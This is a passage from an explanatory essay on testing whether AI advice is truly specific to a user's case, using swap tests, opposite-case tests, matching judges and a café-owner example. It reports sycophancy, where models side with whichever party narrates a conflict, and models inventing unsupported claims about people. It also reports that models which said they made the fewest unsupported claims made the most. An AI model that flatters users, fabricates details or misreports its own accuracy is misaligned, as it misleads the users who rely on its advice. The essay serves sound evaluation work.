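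GPT-4's comments passed a swap test, while similar reviewers failed the opposite-case test. A reviewer can write comments that fit only one paper by discussing its subject, datasets and claims, without checking whether the claims follow from the results. A swap test detects text that ignores the case, and an opposite-case test detects text that mentions the case but doesn't reason from it.

An evaluator can also keep the events the same and change which side the user is on. A good adviser should side with the same person either way. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum, each told once by the person the forum had cleared and once by the other party. The model had to say whether the narrator was in the wrong. In one conflict, it sided with both a 15-year-old angry that their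 mother went out for drinks without making dinner and the mother, who described a much-needed night out with colleagues.

DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3% of the pairs through its API for software developers, but in 43.0% on its ordinary chat website. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern, clearing both narrators 24.2 percentage points more often on the website. Companies can add instructions and other features to their chat products, so an evaluator should test the version that people use.

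A model could get a perfect result on this measure by blaming every narrator, so the evaluator should also count the pairs in which the model blames both. The two stories may contain slightly different facts, since each narrator leaves out different things. Models also don't always give the same answer twice. Klem and Peters ran each website test three times and got the same result every time for 91.4% of the pairs, so random variation can't explain most of the cases in which a model cleared both narrators.

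For the café owner's question, the evaluator could combine several kinds of change:

| Change to the owner's message | Right response |
|---|---|
| The current café sells 420 drinks a day, not 180 | A higher chance of success |
| The new site is on Mill Street, not Park Street, with the same rent and passing trade | No change |
| The owner dreads expanding instead of longing to | The same chance of success, though the recommendation may differ |

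A model could pass the first line just by raising its estimate whenever the number is bigger. To catch this, the evaluator can change the figure in small steps. If the new café needs to sell 300 drinks a day and the old one is the best guide to its sales, the estimated chance of success should rise most steeply around 300. Passing this test doesn't prove that the model's original answer was right, because a model can respond sensibly to every change but start from an estimate that is far too high.

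### Distinctive but false

Several of these designs give higher scores to text that fits one case better than others, and the easiest way to sound specific is to make up details. If a company trained a chatbot on uniqueness ratings, it would probably get more remarks like the one about the chicken farm.

Models often make claims about a person that the facts they were given don't support. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for personalised writing, such as a gift suggestion or a description of the person's flat. An automated judge found that, depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person rested on a stereotype or on nothing. The average ranged from 27% to 59% across tasks and was highest for describing the flat. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 95% of a sample of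 400 claims. Some of the unsupported claims may have been lucky guesses, but a user could not have known which.

Matching tests give some protection against invented details. A made-up figure that contradicts the café's file will point the judge towards the wrong café, so a model gains nothing by guessing at random. But the tests only catch claims that the file can contradict. "Your regulars would feel abandoned if you opened elsewhere" may be invented, but a judge couldn't tell that from the accounts. An analysis with one true identifying detail and nine inventions like that could get a perfect matching score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't guarantee that every statement in a description is correct.

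The evaluator therefore has to score correctness too. Someone with access to the whole file, and to outside information such as local rents, could sort the claims in each analysis into true, false and impossible to check. Asking each model to flag the claims it made up is a poor substitute when comparing models. Sun and colleagues found that the models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most of them, though this pattern is uncertain because it rests on only 12 models.

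Adding the two scores together would be a mistake, because a model could then make up for false claims with more detail. The evaluator could instead ask each judge to underline the sentence that decided the match, and count the match only if the checker finds that sentence true. The evaluator can also report the share of false claims separately and set a limit on it. This takes more work than collecting star ratings, but the checker can examine a random sample of claims if there are too many to check them all.

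### General but good

The opposite objection is that these tests are unfair to sound general advice. "Have a lawyer read the lease" would score nothing in a matching test, although it may be the most useful sentence in the answer. One researcher surveyed by Liang and colleagues said that GPT-4's reviews were less about the paper's content but that this was "okay", because they still gave useful advice on layout and presenting results. According to Baumann and colleagues, participants in another conference's trial preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, though they thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors.

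The objection is correct, and it limits what an evaluator can conclude from a low score. If judges match only 8 of the 40 café analyses, the analyses gave these judges no detectable help in telling the cafés apart, but the owners may still have benefited from reading them.

Sometimes the right advice is the same for everyone. If all 40 owners are considering overpriced leases, a good adviser will tell all 40 not to sign. The judges could then match the analyses to the files only by their reasons, and if the reasons are also alike, the good adviser will score no better than one who hasn't read the files. An opposite-case test, in which the evaluator halves the rent in the file, can separate the two. The good adviser should reconsider, while the other will still say not to sign.

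A user's opinion that general advice helped isn't strong evidence either, since people also give high ratings to texts that tell them nothing. A better test measures what users can do with the advice. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Law and colleagues in which staff in neonatal intensive care chose better treatments after reading text summaries than after looking at graphs of the same data. For the café owners, an evaluator could hide ten harmful clauses in a practice lease and count how many each owner finds. A third of the owners would get no help, a third a printed checklist, and a third the AI system's advice.

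The important comparison is between the AI advice and the checklist. If owners with the AI advice find seven clauses and owners with no help find three, the advice is useful, even if it did poorly in the matching test. But if owners with the checklist also find seven, the advice has helped no more than the checklist, and the company has no grounds for claiming that the system understands their cafés.
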